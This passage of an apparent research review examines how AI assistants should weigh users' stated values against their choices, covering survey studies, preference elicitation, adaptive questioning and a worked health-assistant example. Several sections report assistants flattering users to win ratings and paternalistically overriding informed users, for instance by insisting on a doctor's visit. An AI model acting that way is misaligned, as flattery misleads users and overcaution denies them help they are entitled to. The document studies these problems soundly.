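Each of the last three rows would show an effect only if people changed clearly more answers than they did when the same question was repeated. Suppose people changed 20% of their answers when the question was repeated unchanged, 22% when it was reworded, 21% when it asked about their assistant instead of themselves, and 40% when the task was different. The task would then be the main cause of the gap between survey answers and task answers, and developers would have good reason to ask about values separately for each kind of task.

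To test for differences in grounding, the researchers would predict each person's choices twice from the same weights. One prediction would use the average participant's scores for the two responses, and the other would use the person's own scores from a different session. If the person's own scores predicted their choices better, the survey had recorded their weights correctly, and the first prediction had failed because they disagreed with the average participant about what counts as safe. The scores would also show whether participants saw the three tasks as equally risky. If they thought the hike was more dangerous despite the stated odds, a change in their choices would not show that their weights had changed.

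The experiment would need about 290 independent pairs of answers for each row of the table to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30% in the share of answers that change. Several hundred participants could provide them, but no assistant could ask one user that many questions. An assistant would have to start from whichever explanation fits most people, then watch for signs that a particular user is different.

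## Which should count when words and choices conflict?

Suppose the student has told her assistant to be blunt when an essay is weak, but she gives higher ratings to replies that praise her work. Many PRISM-X participants similarly asked for truthfulness and then rewarded traits that go with flattery. A few more questions might remove the conflict, for example by showing that her ratings are noisy or that she and the assistant mean different things by "blunt". If the conflict remains, the assistant must decide whether to follow her instruction or her ratings in its next reply.

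When a user's words and choices conflict, the question is which evidence the assistant should act on. It could follow her choices, her considered statements, the reasons she gives for her choices, or the norms of an assistant's role. Better prediction can't settle this, because even if a model predicted perfectly how she would rate each response, including that praise would please her, she could still complain that she had asked for something else.

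### One person as citizen and as buyer

Someone's words and choices can conflict even when both are accurate. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) surveyed Americans about self-driving cars that cannot avoid killing someone. In the first of six studies, 76% of 182 people said it would be more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians.

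In another study, people imagined riding in the car with a family member. They still tended to rate the sacrifice as moral, but few wanted to own a car that would make it. On a scale from 1 to 100, their median likelihood of buying one was 19, compared with 50 for a car that protected its passengers at all costs. Another 267 people divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car. The median share given to a car that would kill its passenger to save ten people was 50 points when they judged morality, 50 when they considered other people's cars, and 33 when they considered buying one.

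These people can, without contradiction, believe that everyone would be safer if all cars minimised deaths and still want their own cars to protect them. If one of them asks an assistant to help her respond to a public consultation on car safety, it should probably draw on her views as a citizen. If she asks which car to buy, her wishes as a buyer are more relevant. But her choice also affects pedestrians, and neither her views nor her wishes determine how much their lives should count.

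She may also think the sacrifice is admirable but more than anyone owes. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) gives the example of jumping into a stormy sea to save a drowning person, which is good but not morally required. If she sees the car the same way, her two answers don't conflict. This would fit another finding by Bonnefon and colleagues, that average support for a law requiring such sacrifices stayed below the midpoint of the scale.

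All of these results, including the ones about buying, are survey answers. They show that people answer differently in different roles, but not what anyone would actually buy.

### Following the choice

The student sees the actual replies when she chooses, and she has to live with the result. Her request for bluntness may only describe the kind of student she would like to be. If harsh comments make her stop writing, her preference for praise may be the better guide to what helps her, and an assistant that overrides it puts its judgment of her above her own.

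Choices can also contain information that people fail to put into words. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 people choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. One version of the agent saw only a person's choices, and another saw only the instructions. The researchers tested both versions on 13 new choices by the same person:

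| What the agent received | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| A description that an AI wrote from the person's choices | 73% |
| The person's choices | 74% |

Two well-chosen lottery questions were enough to do as well as the written instructions. But the AI's descriptions did about as well as the choices, so a well-written description can also convey the information.

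The advantage of past choices is also small when the two versions of the agent disagree, which they did on 25% of the new choices. The version that saw past choices led by three points overall, so it was right in about 56% of those disagreements, and the version that saw instructions was right in about 44%.

More importantly, the test counts a person's later choices as the correct answers. Past choices had their largest advantage among people whose lottery choices were least consistent with standard decision theory. Some of those people may have regarded their inconsistencies as mistakes and written instructions to avoid them. An agent that repeated the mistakes would score well on this test while disobeying those instructions.

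Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, developed a theory of when choices mislead. They start with a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that she loves chips and refill the bowl, even though she hopes he will take it away.

Their model applies this to someone viewing a series of items on an online platform. An impulsive part of her moves straight to the next item whenever the current one tempts it. Otherwise, a reflective part decides whether to stay. Four quantities matter:

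- v is the average value of an item to her reflective part, as long as it is still interested.
- W is the value of what she could be doing instead.
- q is the chance, after each item, that her reflective part is still interested.
- p is the chance that an item tempts her impulsive part to continue.

If she visits the platform, the expected results are

items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

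The first term in each formula covers the items she wants to see. The second covers the items she sees after her reflective part wants to stop, each of which lowers her net benefit by W. If the net benefit would be negative, she stays away. The table shows four cases with v = 1.4 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 2.0 |
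| Holds her interest longer | 0.83 | 0 | 6 | 2.4 |
| More tempting | 0.80 | 0.50 | 6 | 1.0 |
| As tempting as she will accept | 0.80 | 0.67 | 7 | 0 |

A platform that only counts items can't distinguish the second case from the third, although she is better off in one and worse off in the other. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when temptation is the only thing that varies, the content that maximises viewing leaves her with no net benefit. If that content becomes any more tempting, she abruptly stops visiting.

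Rating a reply takes more thought than scrolling, so the model fits an assistant less closely. But some evidence suggests that ratings also miss what people endorse later. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed over value judgements or personal decisions to the assistant. The most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a thumbs-up more often than average. The researchers also found users who had sent messages the assistant wrote for them and then regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

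The study can't show how many of the users who approved of a conversation later regretted it. But its findings are consistent with the GPT-4o episode, in which users' approval failed to reveal a fault, and with a smaller result in *It Matters How You Say It* (2026). In that paper, the explanation style that most improved people's accuracy ranked only third in their preferences.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume, rather than show, that the reflective part's preferences are the person's "actual" ones. A supporter of choices can object that the pleasure the student takes in praise is hers too. Temptation can also be good for her in the model. When more tempting content is also more valuable, she can benefit from both up to a point, as with a salad that people eat eagerly. The theory shows that choices can be a poor guide to what someone would endorse, but it doesn't establish that what they would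 endorse should take priority over what they choose.

### Following the considered statement

A user can tell the assistant in writing how to handle a conflict between her words and her ratings, which she can't do with a rating. The student might write, "Don't flatter me, even when I seem to like it." She has then foreseen that she will rate praise highly and asked the assistant not to act on those ratings, so another high rating is no reason to ignore her instruction.

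Most instructions are less careful than that. Ellis and Huang describe a traveller who asks an AI agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C., and gets one with an extremely long layover. Her past bookings would have been a better guide than her words. But her instruction was incomplete and not well considered, since she would probably have changed it if she had seen the itinerary.

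A reasonable test is whether the user knows what her statement will mean in practice and still stands by it. An instruction the student gave when she first opened the app would not pass, but it might if she still stood by it after reading a blunt review and a kind review of her own essay. Working jointly with users can give them this kind of experience. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) cites consumer research in which prompting people to think about trade-offs made their stated preferences more stable.

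People can also reach different conclusions when they reflect at different times. The student might want blunt comments in October, gentle ones during her exams and blunt ones again after graduation. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines reflective endorsement as how far a person still supports a course of events when she looks back on it from a chosen point in time. The answer depends on which point is chosen and how researchers ask the question, and both choices involve judgements about what ought to count.

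Looking back is also less reliable when the assistant has influenced the person judging it. After a year of flattery, a user may sincerely approve of it because she has come to depend on it. She wrote her original instruction before that influence, but also without the year of experience. A practical answer is to let her revise the instruction whenever she likes, but only explicitly. The assistant could point out that she seems to prefer praise and ask whether she wants to change what she wrote. It should not infer a change from her ratings alone.

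If developers don't decide how a model should handle these conflicts, its training will determine how it does. In a follow-up analysis, Ellis and Huang gave each model both a person's choices and that person's instructions. When the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT did so 49% of the time. The researchers suggest that this gap comes from differences in how Anthropic and OpenAI train their models, but they did not test this.

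### Following the reasons for the choice

Users' reasons for a choice can show what they liked about it. If the student says she liked the flattering reply because it told her which paragraphs to keep, the assistant can be blunt about the faults and specific about the strengths. Her instruction and her ratings would then no longer conflict.

*Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) bases its approach on a similar idea from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler. Scheffler holds that valuing something includes treating it as a reason for acting in relevant situations. If a person's values led to a choice, they should therefore appear in her explanation of it.

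They tested this on data from a 2020 public consultation about energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. Each of the 1,376 participants divided 100 points among six options, such as having the municipality take the lead, letting residents do it themselves, leaving it to the market, and investing in storage. Of these, 876 explained at least one choice, giving 3,229 reasons in total. Annotators labelled the reasons using a set of 18 values. The researchers used the five most common: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination.

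They first needed a rough grounding. They counted a value as relevant to an option if at least 20 of the reasons that people gave for the option mentioned it. They then compared five ways to rank one person's values:

- **Choices only.** Each value receives the points that the person gave to every option it is relevant to.
- **Reasons only.** The values she mentions most often rank highest.
- **Reasons as tie-breakers.** The method starts with the ranking from her choices. If two values are tied and she has mentioned only one of them, that one moves ahead.
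- **Reasons over choices.** Suppose her choices rank one value above the value she gives as her reason for an option. The method then stops counting that option's points towards the higher value.
- **Reasons compared across options.** Suppose she explains two options with different values, and both values are relevant to both options. The method then counts each option only towards the value she gave for it, and not towards the other.

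They also tried the last three methods in sequence, starting with the comparison across options and ending with the tie-breakers.

A resident might give 60 points to letting residents do it themselves because she thinks people should make their own decisions, 20 to storage because it would be profitable, and 20 to the market without giving a reason. Cost is relevant to all three options, but nature and self-determination are relevant only to the first two. If each value gets the points of every option it is relevant to, cost comes first with 100, and nature and self-determination get 80 each. Yet her main reason was self-determination, and she never mentioned nature.

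The table shows how each method ranks these three values. The last column shows how often each method agreed with two human judges in the actual study. Those figures come from *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation* (2024), another version of the same paper.

| Method | Cost | Nature | Self-determination | Ranking | Agreement with judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 100 | 80 | 80 | Cost, then the other two tied | 27% |
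| Reasons only | 1 mention | None | 1 mention | Cost and self-determination tied, then nature | 69% |
| Reasons as tie-breakers | 100 | 80 | 80 | Cost, self-determination, nature | 44% |
| Reasons over choices | 40 | 80 | 80 | Nature and self-determination tied, then cost | 60% |
| Reasons compared across options | 40 | 80 | 60 | Nature, self-determination, cost | 22% |
| Last three in sequence | 40 | 0 | 60 | Self-determination, cost, nature | 71% |

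Here the comparison across options wrongly ranks nature first, because it takes points from the two values she mentioned and none from nature. This may help explain why the method did so badly on its own. In the sequence, the next method corrects the error by taking away nature's points, because nature ranks above both of the values she gave as reasons.

The two judges found it difficult to decide, from participants' points and reasons, which of two values mattered more to each person. They agreed on only 122 of the 269 pairs they both judged, and the percentages in the table come from those 122. The sequence therefore beat the reasons alone by just three pairs, 87 to 84.

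The much larger gap between reasons and choices is not strong evidence that reasons should have authority. The judges had read explanations that often named a value, so they were likely to agree with a method that counts such mentions. The choices-only method also used a crude grounding in which cost was relevant to all six options, so it ranked cost first, or tied for first, for every participant. Nobody asked the participants which ranking was right, though Liscio and colleagues say that would have been the best test.

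They also tested a way to decide whom to ask again. Their software picked the people whose choices gave a ranking most different from the one their reasons gave, on the theory that correcting those cases would teach a language model the most about recognising values in text. They simulated the follow-up questions by revealing the annotators' labels for those people's reasons. The model did not learn significantly faster than when the software picked people at random or picked the reasons for which the model's predictions were least certain.

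One likely cause is that the software tended to select people who had written very little. Their reasons left most values tied, which made the two rankings look different even when the person had expressed no real conflict. The rankings also typically differed a lot, by an average of 8 on a scale that runs to 20. The result is discouraging for this way of choosing whom to ask, but asking people about their own conflicts may still be useful, since the simulation never tested that.

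More seriously, people may invent their reasons after they choose. Liscio and colleagues acknowledge the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's argument that moral choices come from intuition, not deliberation. The student may like a reply because it flatters her and then sincerely say she liked it for its advice on structure. The experiments mentioned earlier, in which annotators failed to notice that researchers had swapped their preferences, make this more plausible.

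If she invented her reason, it will be a poor guide to her next rating. It may still deserve some authority, because it shows which standard she is willing to defend. Someone who says she chose a reply for its advice on structure can't easily complain when the next one concentrates on structure. But her reason has this authority only if she accepts the standard when the assistant spells out what it implies. If she gave the reason just to sound serious, it has no more authority than a careless survey answer.

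### Following the norms of the assistant's role

The first three answers all rely on something the user said or did. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that this can't be enough. People's preferences change over time, and an assistant needs some way to decide which ones to act on. One option is to act on what the user would want if she were better informed. That works when she changes her mind because she has learned something, such as how two medicines interact.

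But people also change by drifting, by deliberately taking up a new way of life, or by adapting to surroundings that may be addictive or oppressive. In these cases, their later preferences are no better informed than their earlier ones, so the assistant needs another standard for choosing between them, one that doesn't come from the preferences themselves.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues look for that standard in the assistant's role. They propose that a general-purpose assistant should follow the ideal of a good assistant, and they suggest what this involves:

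- It doesn't assume that it knows what the user wants, or that her wishes in one context apply in another.
- When she faces a hard choice between options that she can't compare, it helps her understand them and doesn't decide for her.
- It recognises that her values can take priority over her immediate requests, and it lets those values change without manipulating them.
- It respects other people. It might try to dissuade a user who wants to hurt someone out of anger, and it might refuse to harm someone directly.

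They add that much of today's training already works this way. Developers often ask raters whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, which concerns what makes a good answer rather than what the rater would personally enjoy.

The role gives some guidance on the student's essays. If she values becoming a better writer, that can outweigh the pleasure of praise, so the assistant shouldn't hide a serious fault. But a good assistant could be blunt or gentle about it, and the role alone doesn't determine which she should get.

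The role has a clearer effect when a user wants something it forbids. Suppose the student asks for the full text of a copyrighted short story because she can't afford the book. She would choose that reply over any other, she would still say she wanted it after careful thought, and her reason is understandable. A role that requires respect for other people could still forbid it, because the author also has a claim.

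Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use a similar example when they discuss how to combine many people's preferences. If most users say they would enjoy a model that can write copyrighted stories, that doesn't show that building one is right once legal and moral considerations are included, and copyright holders might deserve a veto. The assistant's role can therefore be a reason to overrule a user even when her words and choices agree.

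Using that power can seem paternalistic, especially when the user is the only person at risk. Suppose the student understands the risks of combining her two medicines, has talked to a pharmacist and wants a plain list of options. If the assistant still insists on a doctor's visit, it replaces her judgement about her own body with someone else's. Sharma and colleagues warn that an AI may disempower a user by substituting its own value judgements for hers, even when its intentions are good.

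The ideal of a good assistant already includes respect for the user's autonomy, so a good assistant would state its concern once and then give her the list. Protecting an author or a pedestrian is not paternalism, because paternalism means overriding people for their own good. An assistant that declines to help also leaves the user free to act without it, though this is less reassuring for someone who has no other source of advice.

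The more troubling question is who defines the role. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't claim to have a definitive list of norms and want everyone with a stake to negotiate and agree on them. Developers now mostly write the rules themselves, with some non-binding public consultation. A company could present a rule that protects its reputation as part of being a good assistant, and users would struggle to tell the difference. Until there is a fairer process, the role has a stronger claim to authority when it protects other people than when it protects users from themselves.

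### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Some of these disputes depend on facts nobody has measured. Supporters of choices suspect that the student's request for blunt criticism expresses an ideal she would soon abandon, while supporters of statements suspect that she would come to regret her high ratings for praise as lapses. Researchers could test this with users whose instructions and ratings conflict. For a month, a randomly chosen half would use an assistant that followed their instructions, and the rest would use one that followed their ratings. Everyone would then try the other version and decide which to keep, and the researchers would ask again six months later. If nearly everyone kept the version that followed their ratings, it would be hard to argue that they had thought carefully about their instructions.

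A different test could show whether people's reasons are invented. If the student says she values advice on structure, the assistant can offer her two replies, one with good structural advice and no praise, the other with praise and no structural advice. If she keeps choosing the praise, the reason she gave did not drive her ratings.

Neither test would settle the moral questions. Some users might stand by their instructions whenever they think calmly and still choose praise every evening. More data would make that pattern clearer, but it wouldn't show whether the assistant should follow their instructions or their choices. Evidence also can't determine whether an invented reason binds the person who gave it, how to weigh an author's rights against a student's budget, or whether a buyer owes it to strangers to choose the car that might sacrifice her.

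Paternalism raises both empirical and moral questions. Suppose a trial found that when an assistant insists on a doctor's visit, it saves 5 users in every 100 from a decision they would have regretted, and frustrates 60 who had already thought the matter through. Whether it is right to frustrate 12 people for each one spared regret is a moral judgement, and the answer would depend on how serious the regretted decisions were.

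## What each method costs, and how to combine them

The student will ask about her medicines before anyone settles these disputes, so her assistant's developer has to decide what to ask her and what to infer from her behaviour. Surveys, participatory design and application data have different weaknesses, which is a good reason to combine them.

### What users and developers pay

The most obvious requirement is time. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, put the price of a half-hour interview at $33 with an AI interviewer and $163 with a professional. Most of the $33 was a platform fee and a payment to the participant. An assistant that interviewed its own users would probably avoid both, so the interview would mainly require half an hour of the user's time.

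Application data take little of a user's time, but they give her less control over what the assistant concludes about her. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users 215 inferences that a language model had drawn from their chats. Participants were more curious than distressed, though most found at least one inference uncomfortable. Some inferences misrepresented them, and others were correct but revealed things they didn't want the system to know. They were much less comfortable with advertisers and outside apps using the inferences than with the chatbot's provider using them. People willing to show researchers their chat history may worry less about privacy than most, so the study could understate the discomfort.

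Inferences from behaviour can also be out of date. *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (2026) reports a survey of thousands of people about interests that a language model had inferred from the videos they watched. Most were satisfied, but the model's typical errors were including old interests, inferring interests from a few stray videos, and missing main interests. A health assistant could make similar errors if the student spent a week asking about her grandmother's heart tablets.

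In the table, "Judgement" marks an entry that rests on reasoning and not on a study.

| | Surveys | Participatory design | Application data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort per user | Four to eight minutes for 57 items, according to Schwartz | About 15 minutes for Klingefjord and colleagues' participants, but sessions over a year for Lee and colleagues' | Judgement: none for ordinary use. Shenfeld and colleagues asked for 15 choices |
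| Usefulness before first use | Judgement: high, because a user can answer at set-up | Judgement: useful for defaults and limits, less so for one user's priorities | Nothing about the new user, though Eldagla and colleagues' shared weights could serve as a default |
| Fit to the task | Weak: sliders barely improved Chen and colleagues' predictions for individuals | Good for the cases people discuss: conversation beat a pooled model in Blair and colleagues' study of respect | Good for similar tasks: one earlier response improved Deng and colleagues' predictions of ratings |
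| Transfer to new tasks | Broad but weak: Skimina and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.32 with sets of ten everyday acts | Uncertain: Klingefjord and colleagues' test was easy to pass | Mixed: Kirk and colleagues found gains on a new subject, but Ashkinaze and colleagues' models tended to learn style |
| Coverage of people | Wide: Schwartz and Cieciuch tested 49 cultural groups | Often narrow: 15 people finished Lee and colleagues' sessions | Judgement: only people who already use the assistant |
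| Privacy | Judgement: good, because the user chooses what to disclose | Judgement: fair, because she may have to explain her views to others | Depends on who uses the inferences, as Monteiro and colleagues found |
| Openness to correction | Judgement: high, because the answers are in plain words | High: Lee and colleagues' participants compared two models of their views and picked one | Judgement: low unless the assistant shows the user what it has inferred |
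| Risk of rewarding surface features | Judgement: low, though the wording can sway answers | Judgement: low when people explain their reasons, though suggestions can sway them | High: Kirk and colleagues' participants favoured longer replies |

### Combining a survey answer with choices

Suppose a survey at set-up puts the student's weight on autonomy at 0.70, but her first few choices about medicines suggest 0.40. A plain average would be 0.55, but a better estimate gives more influence to the more reliable source. The usual measure of unreliability is the variance, which is the expected squared error. Each source counts in proportion to its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance.

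If the survey's variance is 0.04 and the choices' variance is 0.06, the estimate is

(0.70/0.04 + 0.40/0.06) / (1/0.04 + 1/0.06) = 24.17/41.67 = 0.58

This treats the survey and the choices as two measurements of the same weight. If people's weights shift between a general survey and a medical question, even a perfect survey would miss the medical weight by the size of the shift. Suppose these shifts have a variance of 0.08. As evidence about medical questions, the survey then has a variance of 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12, and the estimate falls to

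(0.70/0.12 + 0.40/0.06) / (1/0.12 + 1/0.06) = 12.5/25 = 0.50

With the grounding scores used earlier for the medication question, urging the student to see a doctor serves her better than listing her options if her weight on autonomy is below 0.636. The last column shows the probability that her weight is below this threshold, assuming the errors are normally distributed.

| Evidence | Estimated weight | Variance | Chance that the doctor's visit is better |
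|---|---|---|---|
| Survey alone, no shift | 0.70 | 0.04 | 38% |
| Choices alone | 0.40 | 0.06 | 83% |
| Both, no shift | 0.58 | 0.024 | 64% |
| Both, with shift | 0.50 | 0.04 | 75% |

An assistant that relied only on the survey would list her options. Both combined estimates favour the doctor's visit, but both are too uncertain to rule out asking her.

The developer can't learn the figure of 0.08 from the student. Measurement error alone would typically put her two estimates √(0.04 + 0.06) = 0.32 apart, so her gap of 0.30 would be unsurprising even without a shift. The developer has to measure many people in both settings and calculate the variance of the gaps between their two weights. If the errors are independent, that variance is the sum of the variances from survey error, choice error and the shift. If the total were 0.18, the shift's variance would be 0.18 − 0.04 − 0.06 = 0.08.

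The developer also needs to know the two error variances, which can be estimated, for example, by repeating the survey and comparing two halves of each person's choices. Otherwise noisy choices will look like shifting values. If people generally put less weight on autonomy in medical questions, the developer should first lower every survey answer by the average difference. The sample must also be fairly large. With 200 people, the 95% range for the shift's variance would be roughly 0.04 to 0.12, but with 20 it would include zero.

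*Personalizing Large Language Model Agents with Small Policy Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of weighting in a program that decides how an AI agent should work for a particular user. The program treats answers from set-up as evidence with limited precision, so later feedback can outweigh them. The researchers tested it on simulated customer-service tasks, with users who preferred either brief or more explanatory replies. The replies' match with that preference averaged 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average fell to 0.55 without the set-up information, but only to 0.69 without later learning.

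That result gives some support for asking a few questions at the start. However, the researchers assigned the preferences themselves, so the set-up information was always right. Learning from feedback should matter more when real users describe themselves inaccurately.

### Choosing the next question

An assistant can use its uncertainty to decide what to ask. For each possible question, it calculates

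expected information = uncertainty now − average uncertainty after the answer

The usual unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities. Suppose the assistant thinks it equally likely that the student wants it to press her about medical risks or to list her options. From earlier users, it knows how often each kind of person says yes to three questions:

| Question | Yes, among users who want pressing | Yes, among users who want a list | Expected information | Chance of then responding as she wants |
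|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you like to make your own decisions? | 80% | 90% | 0.01 bits | 55% |
| Do you prefer bullet points? | 50% | 50% | 0 bits | 50% |
| Should I tell you to ring a pharmacist even when the risk is small? | 85% | 20% | 0.33 bits | 83% |

The concrete question about the pharmacist is by far the best. The assistant can't predict how she will answer the question about bullet points, but it would learn nothing about medical risks from her answer. A program that always asked the question whose answer it was least sure of could waste her time on bullet points.

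Even an informative question may not be worth asking. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) models the choice as a trade-off between better inference and the burden of questions on users. If the assistant were already 95% sure that the student wanted to be pressed, a "no" to the pharmacist question would still leave it 78% sure. It would respond the same way whatever she said, so it should skip the question.

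Choosing questions well can make a survey much shorter. *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) used some of American and British respondents' answers to the World Values Survey to predict their other answers. The program stopped asking when the best remaining question was expected to add too little information, which happened after about 8 of 131 questions on average. Those answers gave 94% of the accuracy improvement that the full set gave. On a second questionnaire, the program asked a quarter of the questions and got 63% of the improvement. Both tests measured how well the program predicted survey answers, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the method may do less well on concrete dilemmas.

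Bose, Li and colleagues tested the idea on AI answers, including answers to medical questions, in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026). Their program first learns which preferences tend to go together, so it can use one reply to infer preferences it hasn't asked about. They scored answers from 0, for a generic answer, to 100, for one written with full knowledge of the user's preferences. On medical questions, answers scored 77 after the program asked users five questions about their preferences, and 73 when users were asked nothing and assumed to have average preferences.

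Averaged over four subjects, five well-chosen questions closed 24% of the gap between assuming average preferences and fully knowing the user's own. Five random questions closed 21%, so most of that small gain came from the learned connections between preferences rather than the choice of questions. The users were simulated, and real ones would answer less consistently.

The calculation also depends on a reasonable model of how the person makes decisions. In simulations reported in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024), questions chosen by the program did about as well as random ones when the simulated person made decisions very differently from how the program assumed. A program that assumes a weighted sum could therefore waste its questions on a user who follows strict rules. *GUIDE* (2026) reduces this problem by accepting rules and free text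 as well as choices between options, and by storing conditional preferences separately from the weights.

### Language models as interviewers

A language model can also make up its own questions as it goes. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) called this generative active task elicitation (GATE) in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*. They divided 388 people between several methods. Some answered GPT-4's questions for five minutes, while others wrote a paragraph of instructions or labelled examples. GPT-4 then predicted which articles they would read, when they would consider it ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses they thought a website should accept.

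The interviews led to better predictions than written instructions in 6 of 10 comparisons, and people generally found them no more demanding. Yes-or-no questions beat written instructions on all three subjects, though the difference was not statistically significant for the moral questions. Concrete cases can also reveal what a rule leaves out. One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu.

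Asking users about their preferences can lead to answers that suit them less than a generic answer would. *PrefDisco* (2025) found this in 29% of combinations of model and task. The models had up to five turns but asked only 1.48 questions on average, and asking more tended to give better results. Choosing questions by expected information also helped. In *BED-LLM* (2025), it led to better film recommendations for simulated users than letting the model choose the questions.

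Real people seem to tolerate AI interviewers well. Respondents in *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) found the interviews relaxed and pleasant. It is less clear that long interviews help a model predict what someone will choose.

Deng and colleagues interviewed American homeowners about windows and doors, then had a language model predict how each person would rate adverts. People spoke for nearly twice as long when the AI interviewer asked follow-up questions instead of only fixed ones, but the predictions were no better. Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, gave 46 adults a written interview about their lives, then 25 dilemmas in which values conflict. The table shows how accurately a model predicted the advert ratings and the dilemma answers. A score of 1 for the adverts means that every predicted rating was exactly right, while the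 score for the dilemmas is essentially the share of answers predicted correctly.

| What the model had to predict | What it knew about the person | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of adverts | Demographic details | 0.731 |
| Ratings of adverts | The same, plus a half-hour interview | 0.743 |
| Ratings of adverts | The same, plus the person's response to one similar advert | 0.787 |
| Answers to dilemmas | Nothing | 0.392 |
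| Answers to dilemmas | A one-hour interview | 0.400 |

Guessing the most common answer to each dilemma scored 0.407, slightly better than using the interview. Su and colleagues had another language model check wrong predictions, and in 85% of them it found nothing in the interview that pointed to the person's choice over the alternatives. People had described their values and fears in general terms, which rarely showed what they would choose in a particular dilemma. With only 46 participants, the study can't rule out a gain of up to about three percentage points from using the interview.

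A person's response to one similar advert improved the predictions more than the whole interview did, which supports asking about cases close to the task. But that response may have helped mainly by showing the model how generously the person rates things. It did not clearly help the model predict how people would rank marketing claims, and ranking is closer to choosing between two answers than rating is. Su and colleagues also recommend short scenarios that resemble the decision, but their four fixed follow-up questions, which were a step in that direction, did not improve accuracy.

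### A health assistant from set-up to use

A health assistant for the student could use all three sources. Before she signs up, a panel of patients, carers and pharmacists would set limits through one of the participatory procedures described earlier. They might require the assistant to always mention a dangerous interaction between medicines. The developer should remove any response that breaks a limit before the assistant compares the rest. Jin and colleagues argue that heavily penalizing such responses is not enough, because an uncertain estimate of what the user wants could still outweigh the penalty.

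This stage fails if the panel leaves out people whose needs differ, such as those who can't easily see a doctor, or if the company can ignore the panel's decisions.

At set-up, the student answers about eight general questions, from which the assistant estimates her weight on autonomy at 0.70. It treats this estimate as weak evidence, since personal data have added little to predictions based on what most people prefer. If it relied too much on her answers, it would leave her to make a medical decision without help because she likes to choose her own essay topics.

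When the user first asks about the painkiller, the assistant asks whether it should tell her to call a pharmacist even when the risk is small. She says yes, which raises from 50% to 81% the chance that she wants the assistant to press her. It then urges her to call a pharmacist and explains why.

Asking the user questions may also make her check the assistant's answer less carefully. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people reviewed AI plans for everyday decisions such as buying a smart lock. Some plans broke a requirement that participants had in front of them. Participants who had first answered two questions about their preferences spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing a plan, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They accepted 52% of the faulty plans unchanged, compared with 39% for the others.

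Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because only the plans that followed questions matched people's stated preferences. But people who had answered questions accepted faulty plans more often when a question had covered the faulty part (60%) than when none had (43%). So after answering a question about pharmacists, the student might miss an error in the advice about when to call one. The assistant should check doses and interactions separately instead of relying on her to notice mistakes.

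Over the following weeks, the assistant updates its estimate from her choices, weighting each by how reliable it is as evidence (precision weighting). It should give little weight to answers she merely accepts, since Zheng and colleagues' results suggest that acceptance partly reflects how closely she reads. Her choices between two answers are better evidence, provided the answers don't also differ in length or flattery. The assistant also needs to keep questions about her grandmother's tablets out of her own profile.

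After a month, the assistant shows the student what it has concluded, in plain words: "You want me to press you about medicines but leave decisions about essays to you." She can correct this or add a rule, such as never hiding a risk. Such reviews take effort and don't catch every error. After spending two hours with each of 20 participants, Yun and colleagues found that 13 were convinced that AI can understand human values, yet the model had tended to overestimate how much people valued self-direction. A health assistant with the same bias would leave too many decisions to its users, and a persuasive summary could get them to accept this. The student should therefore say what she wants before she sees the summary.

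Mistakes at different stages can also reinforce each other. Suppose the student had been distracted and answered no to the pharmacist question. The assistant would start giving her plain lists, which she might accept without much thought because it had asked her first. It would count her acceptance as a preference for lists, and the monthly summary would tell her that she likes to decide for herself, which sounds plausible. To catch this, the assistant could occasionally show her both kinds of answer, within the panel's limits, and ask which she prefers.
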